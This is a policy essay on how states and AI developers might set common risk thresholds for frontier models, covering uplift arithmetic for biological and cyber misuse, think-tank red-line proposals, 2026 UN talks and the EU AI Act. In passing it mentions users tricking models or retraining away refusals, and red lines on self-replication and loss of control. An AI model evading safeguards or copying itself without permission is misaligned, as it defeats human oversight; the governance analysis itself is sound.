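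Developers A and B each assume that a fifth of attempts use their own model. Developer A expects five attempts a year, so one a year would be assisted, and it can allow an uplift of 1 in 100,000 per attempt. Developer B expects only one attempt every two years, so one every ten years would be assisted, and it can allow an uplift of 1 in 10,000, ten times as much.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
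| Attempts per year | 5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts per year that use its model | 1 | 0.1 |
| Risk it may add per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Uplift it may allow per attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Same, with a safeguard that blocks 90% of misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both developers respect the floor as they understand it, but they disagree about how many people try to carry out such attacks. Intelligence agencies are better placed than either company to judge that number.

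No test can measure an uplift this small directly. Even 300,000 mock attempts with no successes would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success was below 1 in 100,000. A developer therefore has to break the attack into stages and test each one. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing biological attacks into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an unaided novice has a 10% chance of completing each stage after succeeding at those before it, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000.

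A model that doubles the novice's chance at one stage doubles the overall chance, adding 1 in 100,000, which is exactly A's limit. B could accept a model that doubles the chance at three stages, which adds 7 in 100,000, but not at four, which adds 15 in 100,000. A model at the Berkeley threshold, which is 25 points at a single stage, would add 2.5 in 100,000, which is over A's limit but well within B's.

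These results depend heavily on the novice's assumed starting chance of success at each stage. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, the same 25-point gain at one stage would add about 1 in 500 to the chance of a successful attack, which is 200 times A's limit and 20 times B's. A threshold can therefore be dangerously loose if it is based on too low a starting chance. The formula also leaves out people who would never have tried without a model's help.

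Safeguards change the result just as much. If filters and monitoring block 90% of misuse, only a tenth as many attempts get the model's help, and each developer can allow ten times the uplift. Developer A could then release a model as capable as the one B would release without safeguards.

This relief depends on the 90% estimate being right. If A's safeguard blocks only half of the misuse, A adds five times its share of the risk. If someone publishes a way round the safeguard and it blocks nothing, A alone uses up the whole allowance meant for ten developers. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards entirely, because users can trick a model into answering or retrain it to remove its refusals. That seems right for models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot monitor or recall. It may be too strict for a model offered only through the developer's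 own service, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

A calculation for cyberattacks using published data suggests that 90% may be far too low. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They estimate that, for a model able to carry out a full network intrusion, a provider would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of its level under public release to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They treat this as a target for auditors to test rather than a finding, because they assumed several of the inputs. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law on frontier models, where it applies to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

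### Sharing one allowance

In the example, someone has already divided the allowance among the ten developers. If each developer instead reads the floor as a limit on its own models and claims all of it, together they may add 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what the states agreed, even if they all act in good faith. A floor worded as a limit on risk from "a model" encourages this reading, as do thresholds such as Berkeley's, which apply to one model at a time and so don't limit the total.

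Equal shares create a different problem, because a developer's present share of misuse is a poor guide to the risk it would pose after releasing a more dangerous model. Suppose that attackers use a small developer C's model in only 1% of the five yearly attempts. C's share of the allowance would let it tolerate an uplift of 1 in 5,000 per attempt, twenty times A's limit. But attackers can choose which model to use. If C's became known as the most helpful and all five attempts used it, C would add 1 in 1,000 a year, again ten times the entire floor.

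One solution is to set the same limit on uplift for every model. With five attempts a year, a ceiling of 1 in 50,000 per attempt would keep the yearly total at 1 in 10,000 whichever model attackers chose. No one would have to divide the allowance among developers, or redivide it when an eleventh arrived. The ceiling would still need a safety margin, because attackers can combine models. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents at exploiting software weaknesses.

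A common ceiling would not work if each developer could choose what to measure uplift against. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that counts its competitors' expected models in the baseline may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this would exclude two models that gave an attacker the same help, since neither would be unique. Ziosi and colleagues point out that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, and require the new ones to introduce no more risk. That rule keeps total risk steadier than a series of comparisons in which each new AI model may add a little more risk than the last.

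Google DeepMind's framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, states that its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that any company may exceed, and a shared way of measuring it so that outsiders can compare models. They say that auditors could check much of this now, but that no existing body could enforce it across companies.

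### How far the estimates can be trusted

Every number in the worked example would need evidence, much of which is missing. For their 2026 paper on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on what the state of the art is, even though the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires state-of-the-art methods.

Some of the weaknesses they describe can make risk estimates too low. Risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many of them give a lower bound, while setting a limit calls for something nearer an upper bound. Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. In the example, doubling a novice's chance at all five stages would multiply the overall chance by 32. A developer that tested one stage and assumed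 that nothing had changed at the others would estimate only a doubling.

Actuaries can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can check an AI risk model this way because the catastrophes it describes have not happened. As attackers build AI into their work, it also becomes harder to estimate the baseline of what they could do without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its assumptions with trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI.

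Where data are missing, researchers ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure similar to one the nuclear industry uses. Researchers pair each number in a risk model with an indicator, such as an AI model's test score. Experts independently estimate how the number would change at different scores, discuss their answers, and estimate again. The researchers then combine the second set of estimates. For each number, a four-step protocol designed to reduce overconfidence yields each expert's best guess and a range around it.

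Estimates made with this procedure can still differ widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human experts with AI systems playing the part of experts, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. The humans expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large, which is as wide as the gap between developers A and B. The paper presents its results as a starting point, not a forecast. Jackson and colleagues see promise in AI estimators because qualified humans are scarce, but they note that using AI systems to judge the dangers of AI is circular.

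Cyberattacks are the easier case because they happen constantly and leave records. Even so, the $500 billion estimate of yearly worldwide damage that Anterola and colleagues use has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. American victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

Biological weapons have been the standard example of a red line, but nobody can yet complete the calculation for them. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological attacks is too limited to support any number. The Berkeley recommendations cite one earlier attempt, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, to estimate how often a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic. Gryphon estimated once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics heavily disputed even that range.

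Company thresholds make the problem harder because they measure different things. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm that would follow, so the same model could pass one without reaching the other. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, because an earlier version had put off setting one and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category.

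Anterola and colleagues respond by proposing a lowest threshold that does not depend on their estimate of damage. It applies when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model had done so before 2026. In tests of two models released that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. The test has to fix how much computing the model may use, since more computing improves results. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws and breaking into well-defended systems. The proposal makes the rule much easier to check, but it sets the level by a visible jump in ability instead of an agreed amount of risk.

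### What rough estimates are good for

Defenders of risk modelling reply that a rough estimate is better than none, because companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk modelling is meant to support reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and that building a risk model helps even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it makes assumptions explicit. Two risk models that give different estimates of the total damage may also show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

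The worked example supports part of this reply. The calculation shows developers A and B that they disagree about the number of attempted attacks, so they can ask someone who knows more about that. Without it, they could argue indefinitely about whether a model was dangerous. A rough estimate can also be enough to identify a large breach. A model that appears to add a hundred times its share of the risk is probably over the limit even if the estimate is ten times too high.

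However, if estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer cannot use them to judge close cases, such as whether a model that uses 80% of its allowance is safe to release. The developer could allow for that error by staying at a tenth of its limit, but for A this would mean an uplift of no more than 1 in a million per attempt. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to revise its assumptions instead, which is the danger that Koessler and colleagues saw in any firm limit on risk. More detailed estimates would not necessarily help. Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building on such sparse data, since the added precision may be false.

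States could remove some of this freedom by fixing the shared assumptions along with the floor: how many attempts to expect, what a novice can do unaided, and how far a safeguard can be assumed to reduce risk before an outsider has tested it. Developers A and B would then draw the same threshold from the same test results. The common numbers might still be wrong, and an error would affect every developer, but only one set would need correcting. Developers would still test models and design safeguards, which they are best placed to do. Regulators would need their own modellers, as in banking, where supervisors have long had to check firms' risk models.

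The workshop's suggestions on who should do this work were similar, but gave developers a larger role. Some participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, while outside evaluators challenge and extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. Participants generally preferred to update the models when the evidence changed, such as after the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

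## Think-tank proposals for a common floor

By the end of 2024, several companies had published their own thresholds, but governments had agreed on none. Research organisations have proposed two ways to set a common floor. Some want states to write it, as they did for nuclear power and aviation. Others want to base it on commitments companies have already made, which those companies would find hard to oppose.

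### A floor written by states

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked governments preparing for the Paris summit of February 2025 to agree that the world needs standardised international thresholds, to adopt interim ones and improve them over time, and to agree on common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", "deception" and "control". It also recommended that each country create a national regulator by the end of 2025 to put the international standards into practice.

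Under the interim thresholds, a model would count as particularly risky if it could help to synthesise biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. The centre also proposed an upper threshold for the computation used in training. It cited 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, but did not choose a figure. It drew these indicators partly from companies' safety frameworks, so a floor set by states would still be based partly on developers' own criteria.

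The centre calls these risk thresholds, but none of them states a probability or a severity of harm. As earlier sections define the terms, they are mostly capability thresholds, which a hybrid design would leave to developers. States could test whether a model crosses them, but would also have to deal with the existing dispute over how much help with synthesis is too much, and for whom. The centre proposes describing the thresholds in words first and having experts turn them into numerical benchmarks where they can.

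National regulators would do most of the enforcement. The centre's model is nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines which regulatory bodies a country should have and what they should do, such as granting and withdrawing licences or inspecting plants, and each country decides how to organise them. Countries with adequate AI laws could also accept one another's rulings, so that a model declared low-risk in one could enter the others' markets without further procedures. However, the common floor would then be only as strict as the most lenient regulator whose rulings the others accept.

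The summits would revise the thresholds regularly until a more formal body took over, perhaps one that grew from the network of AI safety institutes. The Paris summit does not appear to have adopted any part of this scheme.

### What older industries do

The centre had earlier studied four industries that can harm the public and already have mature safety rules. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that in all four, government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products or plants stay within that limit.

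| Industry | Source of international standards | Example of a national limit | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | International Atomic Energy Agency | United States: less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year | A safety analysis, which it updates regularly |
| Food | Codex Alimentarius, a collection of UN food standards | Maximum pesticide residues | In Japan, a plan that identifies hazards and the points in production where it controls them |
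| Medicines | World Health Organization and an international harmonisation body | Benefits to patients must outweigh the harms | Trials before sale and monitoring afterwards |
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | United States: less than one critical system failure in a billion flight-hours | Safety cases, technical assessments and studies |

AI companies choose the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it, and public safety institutes test a model only if its developer grants access. Behrens and Özcan say this inverts the practice in other fields.

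International standards in these industries are limited. Many of the nuclear agency's standards are not binding, and they leave numerical limits to national authorities. France's limit on reactor failure is one in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the American one, although both countries belong to the same international system. The thresholds of Developers A and B in the previous section's example also differed by a factor of ten, but two AI companies in the same city can apply different thresholds, while every reactor operator in France has to meet the French limit.

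The study therefore offers good precedents for the part of a hybrid design in which states fix the acceptable risk. It offers fewer for leaving the translation step to the company, because regulators usually do much of that work too. American aviation authorities, for example, also prescribe rules for design and maintenance.

British nuclear regulation comes closest to a hybrid. The regulator puts less weight on numerical thresholds and requires each operator to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The operator writes a safety case that sets out the hazards and justifies its measures, and the regulator judges each case individually. Australian aviation works in a similar way, which has helped its regulator accommodate new technologies such as drones. In both systems the company has wide discretion over its methods but can't approve its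 own argument, and the British regulator can withhold or revoke a licence.

#### Whether AI has enough data

Many people doubt that numbers like those in the table would work for AI, which changes constantly and has had few incidents to learn from. Some participants in the Paris session raised this objection, according to the published account, and others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

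Regulators can choose an acceptable level of risk without a record of accidents. Behrens and Özcan describe how the American nuclear regulator used the risk from other forms of energy production as a benchmark, and how British officials compared the risk from nuclear plants with the risk of death from everyday activities such as road traffic. Governments could make similar comparisons for AI now, for instance with the risk people already face from natural pandemics.

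Showing that a particular system meets the chosen level of risk is harder than choosing the level. Engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results to estimate the risk from a reactor that has never had an accident. The stages of a biological attack are harder to estimate this way, because few people have attempted them and attackers, unlike valves, adapt. The missing data are a reason to doubt developers' estimates, but a much weaker reason for states to put off deciding what risk they would tolerate.

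The Centre for Future Generations proposes using expert consensus to fill the gap, as radiology and food safety do where experiments are scarce. Experts on AI risk have less to build on. The 22 who met for the 2026 workshop on risk modelling could not agree on the best current methods. They might still agree that a model able to copy itself without permission needs special treatment, which is the kind of threshold the centre wants to start with.

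Behrens and Özcan also found that safety rules often arrived late, and they want AI policy to avoid this. The United States, for example, passed its safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. Their aviation example shows that mature systems can fail too. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, after Boeing had failed to share critical information about an automated flight control feature with regulators and pilots. Aviation had strict numerical limits and an agency that could withhold licences, but the agency depended on what the manufacturer told it. A hybrid design would have the same weakness wherever developers hold the evidence.

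### A floor assembled from company promises

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. It proposes that the agreement "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to shared thresholds.

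More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who later proposed common limits among developers, and Anthropic's chief information security officer have also signed. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but by July 2026 it had not published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul.

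The campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, social scoring, systems that pose as humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication without human permission. Scientists from China and the West had jointly opposed the last of these in Beijing in 2024. Many of the examples concern uses that company frameworks barely cover, so company promises could provide only part of a common floor.

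Red lines and company thresholds differ even when they cover the same subject. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, while company thresholds are conditional. The campaign's own example is OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards, after which work could resume. Merging such promises would produce a list of points at which every developer must add safeguards or wait. This list would be useful and close to a hybrid design, but it would prohibit very little outright.

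#### CeSIA's plan to merge company thresholds

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, runs the campaign with The Future Society. It wants to analyse the frameworks of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and combine them into one set of thresholds for unacceptable risk. Campaigners could then tell governments that every major laboratory already supports the minimum. CeSIA began this work with a workshop in New York in October 2025.

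It suggested starting with AI systems that speed up AI research, for which OpenAI and Anthropic both had thresholds. OpenAI's applied if a new generation of models took a fifth of the time to develop that it would have taken in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's applied if effective computing power grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth at about 35 times a year, so its threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times in one year.

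The companies measured different things from different starting points, so this comparison is simplified. If a new generation normally takes 20 weeks, Anthropic's threshold would fall at about 10 weeks and OpenAI's at 4. A developer that produced a new generation every 7 weeks would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The only limit that both companies already support is the looser one, at 4 weeks.

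The example also became outdated quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its newer threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. A floor set at five times the normal pace would not have applied.

### Whether the minimum settles at the weakest company's level

Taken literally, a minimum that every company already accepts would be only as strict as the weakest company's commitments. It would use the loosest version of each threshold and omit any risk that even one company leaves out. Behrens and Özcan give an example from the frameworks of late 2024. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic promised to halt both development and release, while OpenAI promised only to halt release. The common minimum would be a halt on release, which would not prevent thieves from stealing an unreleased model.

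If the common floor is a strict minimum of company policies, adding a company can only lower it. Anthropic's policy no longer has a threshold for cyberattacks, so a floor that included Anthropic would not cover them. If it also had to include the Seoul signatories that never published a framework, it would be empty. Companies would have a reason to loosen their policies before the policies were merged, because any one company could lower the standard for all.

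The campaign's organisers accept that red lines are the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, but they see this as an advantage, because even rivals want to avoid a catastrophe. They also want companies' definitions of critical capabilities to be stronger as well as more alike. CeSIA considers many company thresholds weak or vague, and easy to reinterpret when the next model is ready. Alongside the merger, it plans to use expert surveys to propose thresholds, and to follow GovAI's method of setting the acceptable risk first.

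A better defence of merging is that a low limit can be worth having if nobody can withdraw it. Since August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened the promises to pause in their frameworks. If governments had written even the weakest of those promises into law then, the law would probably be stricter than what the companies promise today. On this view, when the merger happens matters more than exactly where the limit is set, and the best time may already have passed.

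States could instead adopt the strongest version of each promise that companies have made. Judging by the 2025 study that graded twelve company frameworks, this would produce a much better floor, but it would still meet only a little over half of what the graders wanted. Campaigners would also lose their most persuasive argument, because no single company supports all of these promises in their strongest form.

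Company limits can be stricter than government ones. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give up limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. On those two uses, a floor set by the US government alone might have been lower than one set by the company.

One critic of the Call argued that its examples are unclear because they lack a recognisable trigger, that AI models may already have crossed the line on weapons of mass destruction, and that people may have signed while imagining very different policies. An organiser replied that nuclear and aviation limits don't mark natural boundaries either. He said regulators could have set them ten times higher or lower, and what matters is that a limit exists. He would leave the technical definitions to an expert body that could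 update them outside the treaty text.

The reply is fair for numerical thresholds, since any point on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary. It doesn't help with a prohibition that has no scale, such as one against "facilitating" weapons development. It also lets experts appointed by the signatory states, rather than the states themselves, decide most of what the floor contains. CeSIA also warns against drawing lines too early. OpenAI hesitated to publish GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and CeSIA now thinks that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

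### The London session

In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed meeting in London to discuss which AI risks are unacceptable and how to enforce limits on them. They came from governments, safety institutes, frontier AI companies, universities, civil society and bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their concerns into seven domains:

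- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Only three of these (loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks) match the domains that most company frameworks share. For the rest, states would have to write most of the floor themselves. The Global Call's organisers report that six similar domains came up independently in every workshop they have held. This suggests some agreement about broad subjects, but the campaign ran the workshops itself, and agreement on subjects does not establish agreement on thresholds.

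The specific red lines are more tentative. The Future Society presents them as ideas that gathered notable support, not as a consensus, and the meeting's confidentiality rule prevents readers from knowing which participants backed which idea. Some are precise enough to test, such as a ban on models that update their own weights in real time, or on giving a model access to the hardware that runs it. Others are very broad. For example, participants wanted to forbid AI systems from giving any information that can assist in developing weapons of mass destruction, which, read strictly, would include much of what an undergraduate chemistry course teaches.

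Several participants suggested extending the existing conventions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI through litigation and international court rulings. They preferred this to a new treaty, which might turn out weaker than the existing ones. Extending the conventions would give the floor a firm legal basis, but it would leave open how much help a model may give, because the conventions contain no measure of that.

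On loss of control, participants proposed starting from companies' own documents, with regulators checking whether each developer keeps to its published framework. Unlike CeSIA's merger, this needs no common standard, so one company's weak framework cannot lower the requirements for the others. But it gives companies a reason to promise little. Participants also recognized that AI systems are already improving their successors and that this process is continuous, which makes any particular limit contentious. They also doubted limits on computation, such as the one in the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computation.

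#### Harmonisation without a treaty

Participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was a mistake. They expected governments to avoid binding international limits while competing over AI and worrying about their economies. Countries could make progress sooner by writing red lines into public procurement, financing agreements and sector-specific rules. They could also adapt a common model law and coordinate enforcement of existing data, consumer and competition laws. The OECD would supply shared vocabulary, safety institutes would work on thresholds for advanced capabilities, and standards bodies would turn red lines into technical requirements.

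This is a notable shift for an organisation that three months earlier had helped to launch a call for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The two positions can coexist, because similar national rules are easier to combine later. But gradual harmonisation gives up the main benefit a common floor was supposed to provide, because until enough countries join, a developer that dislikes the rules can withdraw its service from the countries that have them, as participants feared.

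#### Licensed certifiers

The London participants also discussed who should check compliance. In one proposal, which its supporters call an independent oversight marketplace, governments set safety outcomes and acceptable levels of risk, then license private organisations of subject experts as certifiers. The certifiers work out technical criteria that meet the government's requirements and test models against them. A developer that fails could lose its licence to operate, and one that passes receives a seal of approval it can show to customers. The precedent is UL Solutions, which certifies product safety.

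Under the proposal, governments would still agree the prohibitions, but developers would have a much smaller role in translating them into thresholds. This addresses one of the oldest complaints about company thresholds, that the same firm writes the rule and decides whether it has complied. It also lets governments draw on expertise they struggle to hire.

However, the disagreement between developers A and B could reappear between two certifiers. One might assume five attempted attacks a year and the other one every two years. If developers can choose their certifier, they will prefer the second, which gives certifiers a commercial reason to assume fewer attacks. Certifiers of electrical goods face less of this pressure because a product that catches fire exposes a bad test fairly soon, whereas a mistaken estimate of catastrophic risk might not come to light until a catastrophe happens,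 if ever. Governments could assign certifiers or fix the shared assumptions themselves. Certifiers would also need access to information that companies may withhold as trade secrets, a problem that participants raised and Boeing's conduct illustrates.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The Global Call set an ambitious deadline, giving governments about fifteen months to reach an agreement. When CeSIA looked for precedents of quick global treaties, it allowed up to two and a half years from the emergence of a credible threat. By early December 2026, governments had completed none of the steps the campaign had laid out.

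| What the campaign hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | The summit does not appear to have produced common thresholds |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The panel published a general report in July and a brief on misaligned AI agents in September |
| The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produces a document on red lines in July 2026 | The two co-chairs published a summary of the discussion |
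| By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution welcomes red lines, or a group of ministers opens treaty negotiations | Neither appears to have happened by early December |

The Dialogue, the best opportunity to agree on a common floor, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened it with four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable development think tank, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists human rights instead of red lines, so he may have presented the two together. The UN's scientific panel warned at the meeting that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities.

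Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions in their summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The co-chairs gave more room to other matters. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists their four areas of agreement, and the first two are the benefits and wider implications of AI, and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also names the protection of human rights and children as a recurring theme and does not mention red lines. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, after the Call's deadline.

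The emphasis on unequal access reflects more than timidity, and it makes a common floor difficult. Most of the 163 countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Their governments have more to gain from computing power and training than from a limit on models that only a few companies can build, even though an engineered pandemic would reach their countries too.

The subject gained attention quickly in the following months. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five statements four years earlier,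 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same publication describes the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held on 23 September at France's initiative.

The main obstacle, US opposition to global governance of AI, was plain in the same weeks. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. The United States and China did conclude a narrow deal on AI incidents, outside the UN's universal process.

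Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at the General Assembly, backed by independent oversight. On 24 November he asked countries to develop one within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would be late 2027, almost a year after the Call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not include any prohibitions. The last 2026 event on the London participants' list is the G20 summit, hosted by the United States in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

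The campaign's organisers point out that treaties can begin without the great powers. Smaller states and civil society produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 although the largest military powers stayed out. An AI floor would gain less from such a start, because most countries that joined would have no frontier models to give up, whereas countries that join the mine treaty give up their own mines. Without the United States, they could regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only by setting conditions for selling models in their own markets.

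## Laws that name the harm and leave thresholds to developers: the EU and California

The European Union sets conditions for selling AI models in its market, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them against the developers of the most advanced models. California, home to several leading developers, has had a law on such models since January 2026. Both laws name catastrophic harms and leave each developer to decide which capabilities bring a model too close to causing them, so they are the closest thing to a hybrid design now in force. But neither sets how much risk of those harms a developer may accept.

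### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans a list of practices. Other articles instead impose duties on providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop models such as those behind chatbots and put them on the market.

The bans cover systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company cannot make a banned practice lawful by adding safeguards, apart from narrow exceptions such as police use of live facial recognition in serious cases. Article 5 is therefore close to a list of red lines, and the maximum fine for crossing one is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

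EU legislators have already lengthened the list of banned practices from eight to ten, by amending the Act in July 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 2 December the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who have not consented. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, presents the change as stronger protection for children. The Commission had proposed the amending law in November 2025, so the revision took about eight months, which is longer than a company usually needs to change its own rules but shorter than a treaty usually takes.

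None of the ten bans concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company may never sell a social scoring system in the EU, but it may sell a model that could help someone make a pathogen if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. One likely reason is that a social scoring system does what the ban forbids whenever it works as intended, while a general-purpose model causes such harm only if someone misuses it or it goes wrong. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

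### Duties on the most advanced models

The important provision for catastrophic harms is Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to test these models by state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from their "development, the placing on the market, or the use". The article sets no threshold for the testing, assessment or mitigation.

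A Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over several rounds of comments from providers and civil society, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, together with a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs. They had drafted it for between five and fifteen providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ compute threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

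Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but Article 55 binds them either way. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Signing gives a provider a known way to argue that it complies, but the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

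Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list. Whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether it has published a framework. Meta has a public framework but would not sign, while Mistral signed although it had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give a framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, but the public may never see that framework in full.

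### Four named risks and the provider's own tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

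This list is longer than the one ministers adopted in Seoul. Each provider must also look for further risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each of the four, the provider then defines "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. Under the Code, the provider must define the tiers by what the model can do, but may add other measures such as risk estimates. It must be possible to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level.

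The first effect of these rules is that a signatory cannot drop any of the four named risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a category for cyberattacks, but the framework the company gives the AI Office, which may be a separate document, must include tiers for them. For other risks, a provider may use another test instead of tiers.

Providers must always define a tier that their models have not reached. When a model reaches the highest tier, the provider has to add a higher one, so the scale has no top. Reaching a tier triggers the safeguards the provider has attached to it, but no level of ability is itself forbidden. Providers must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

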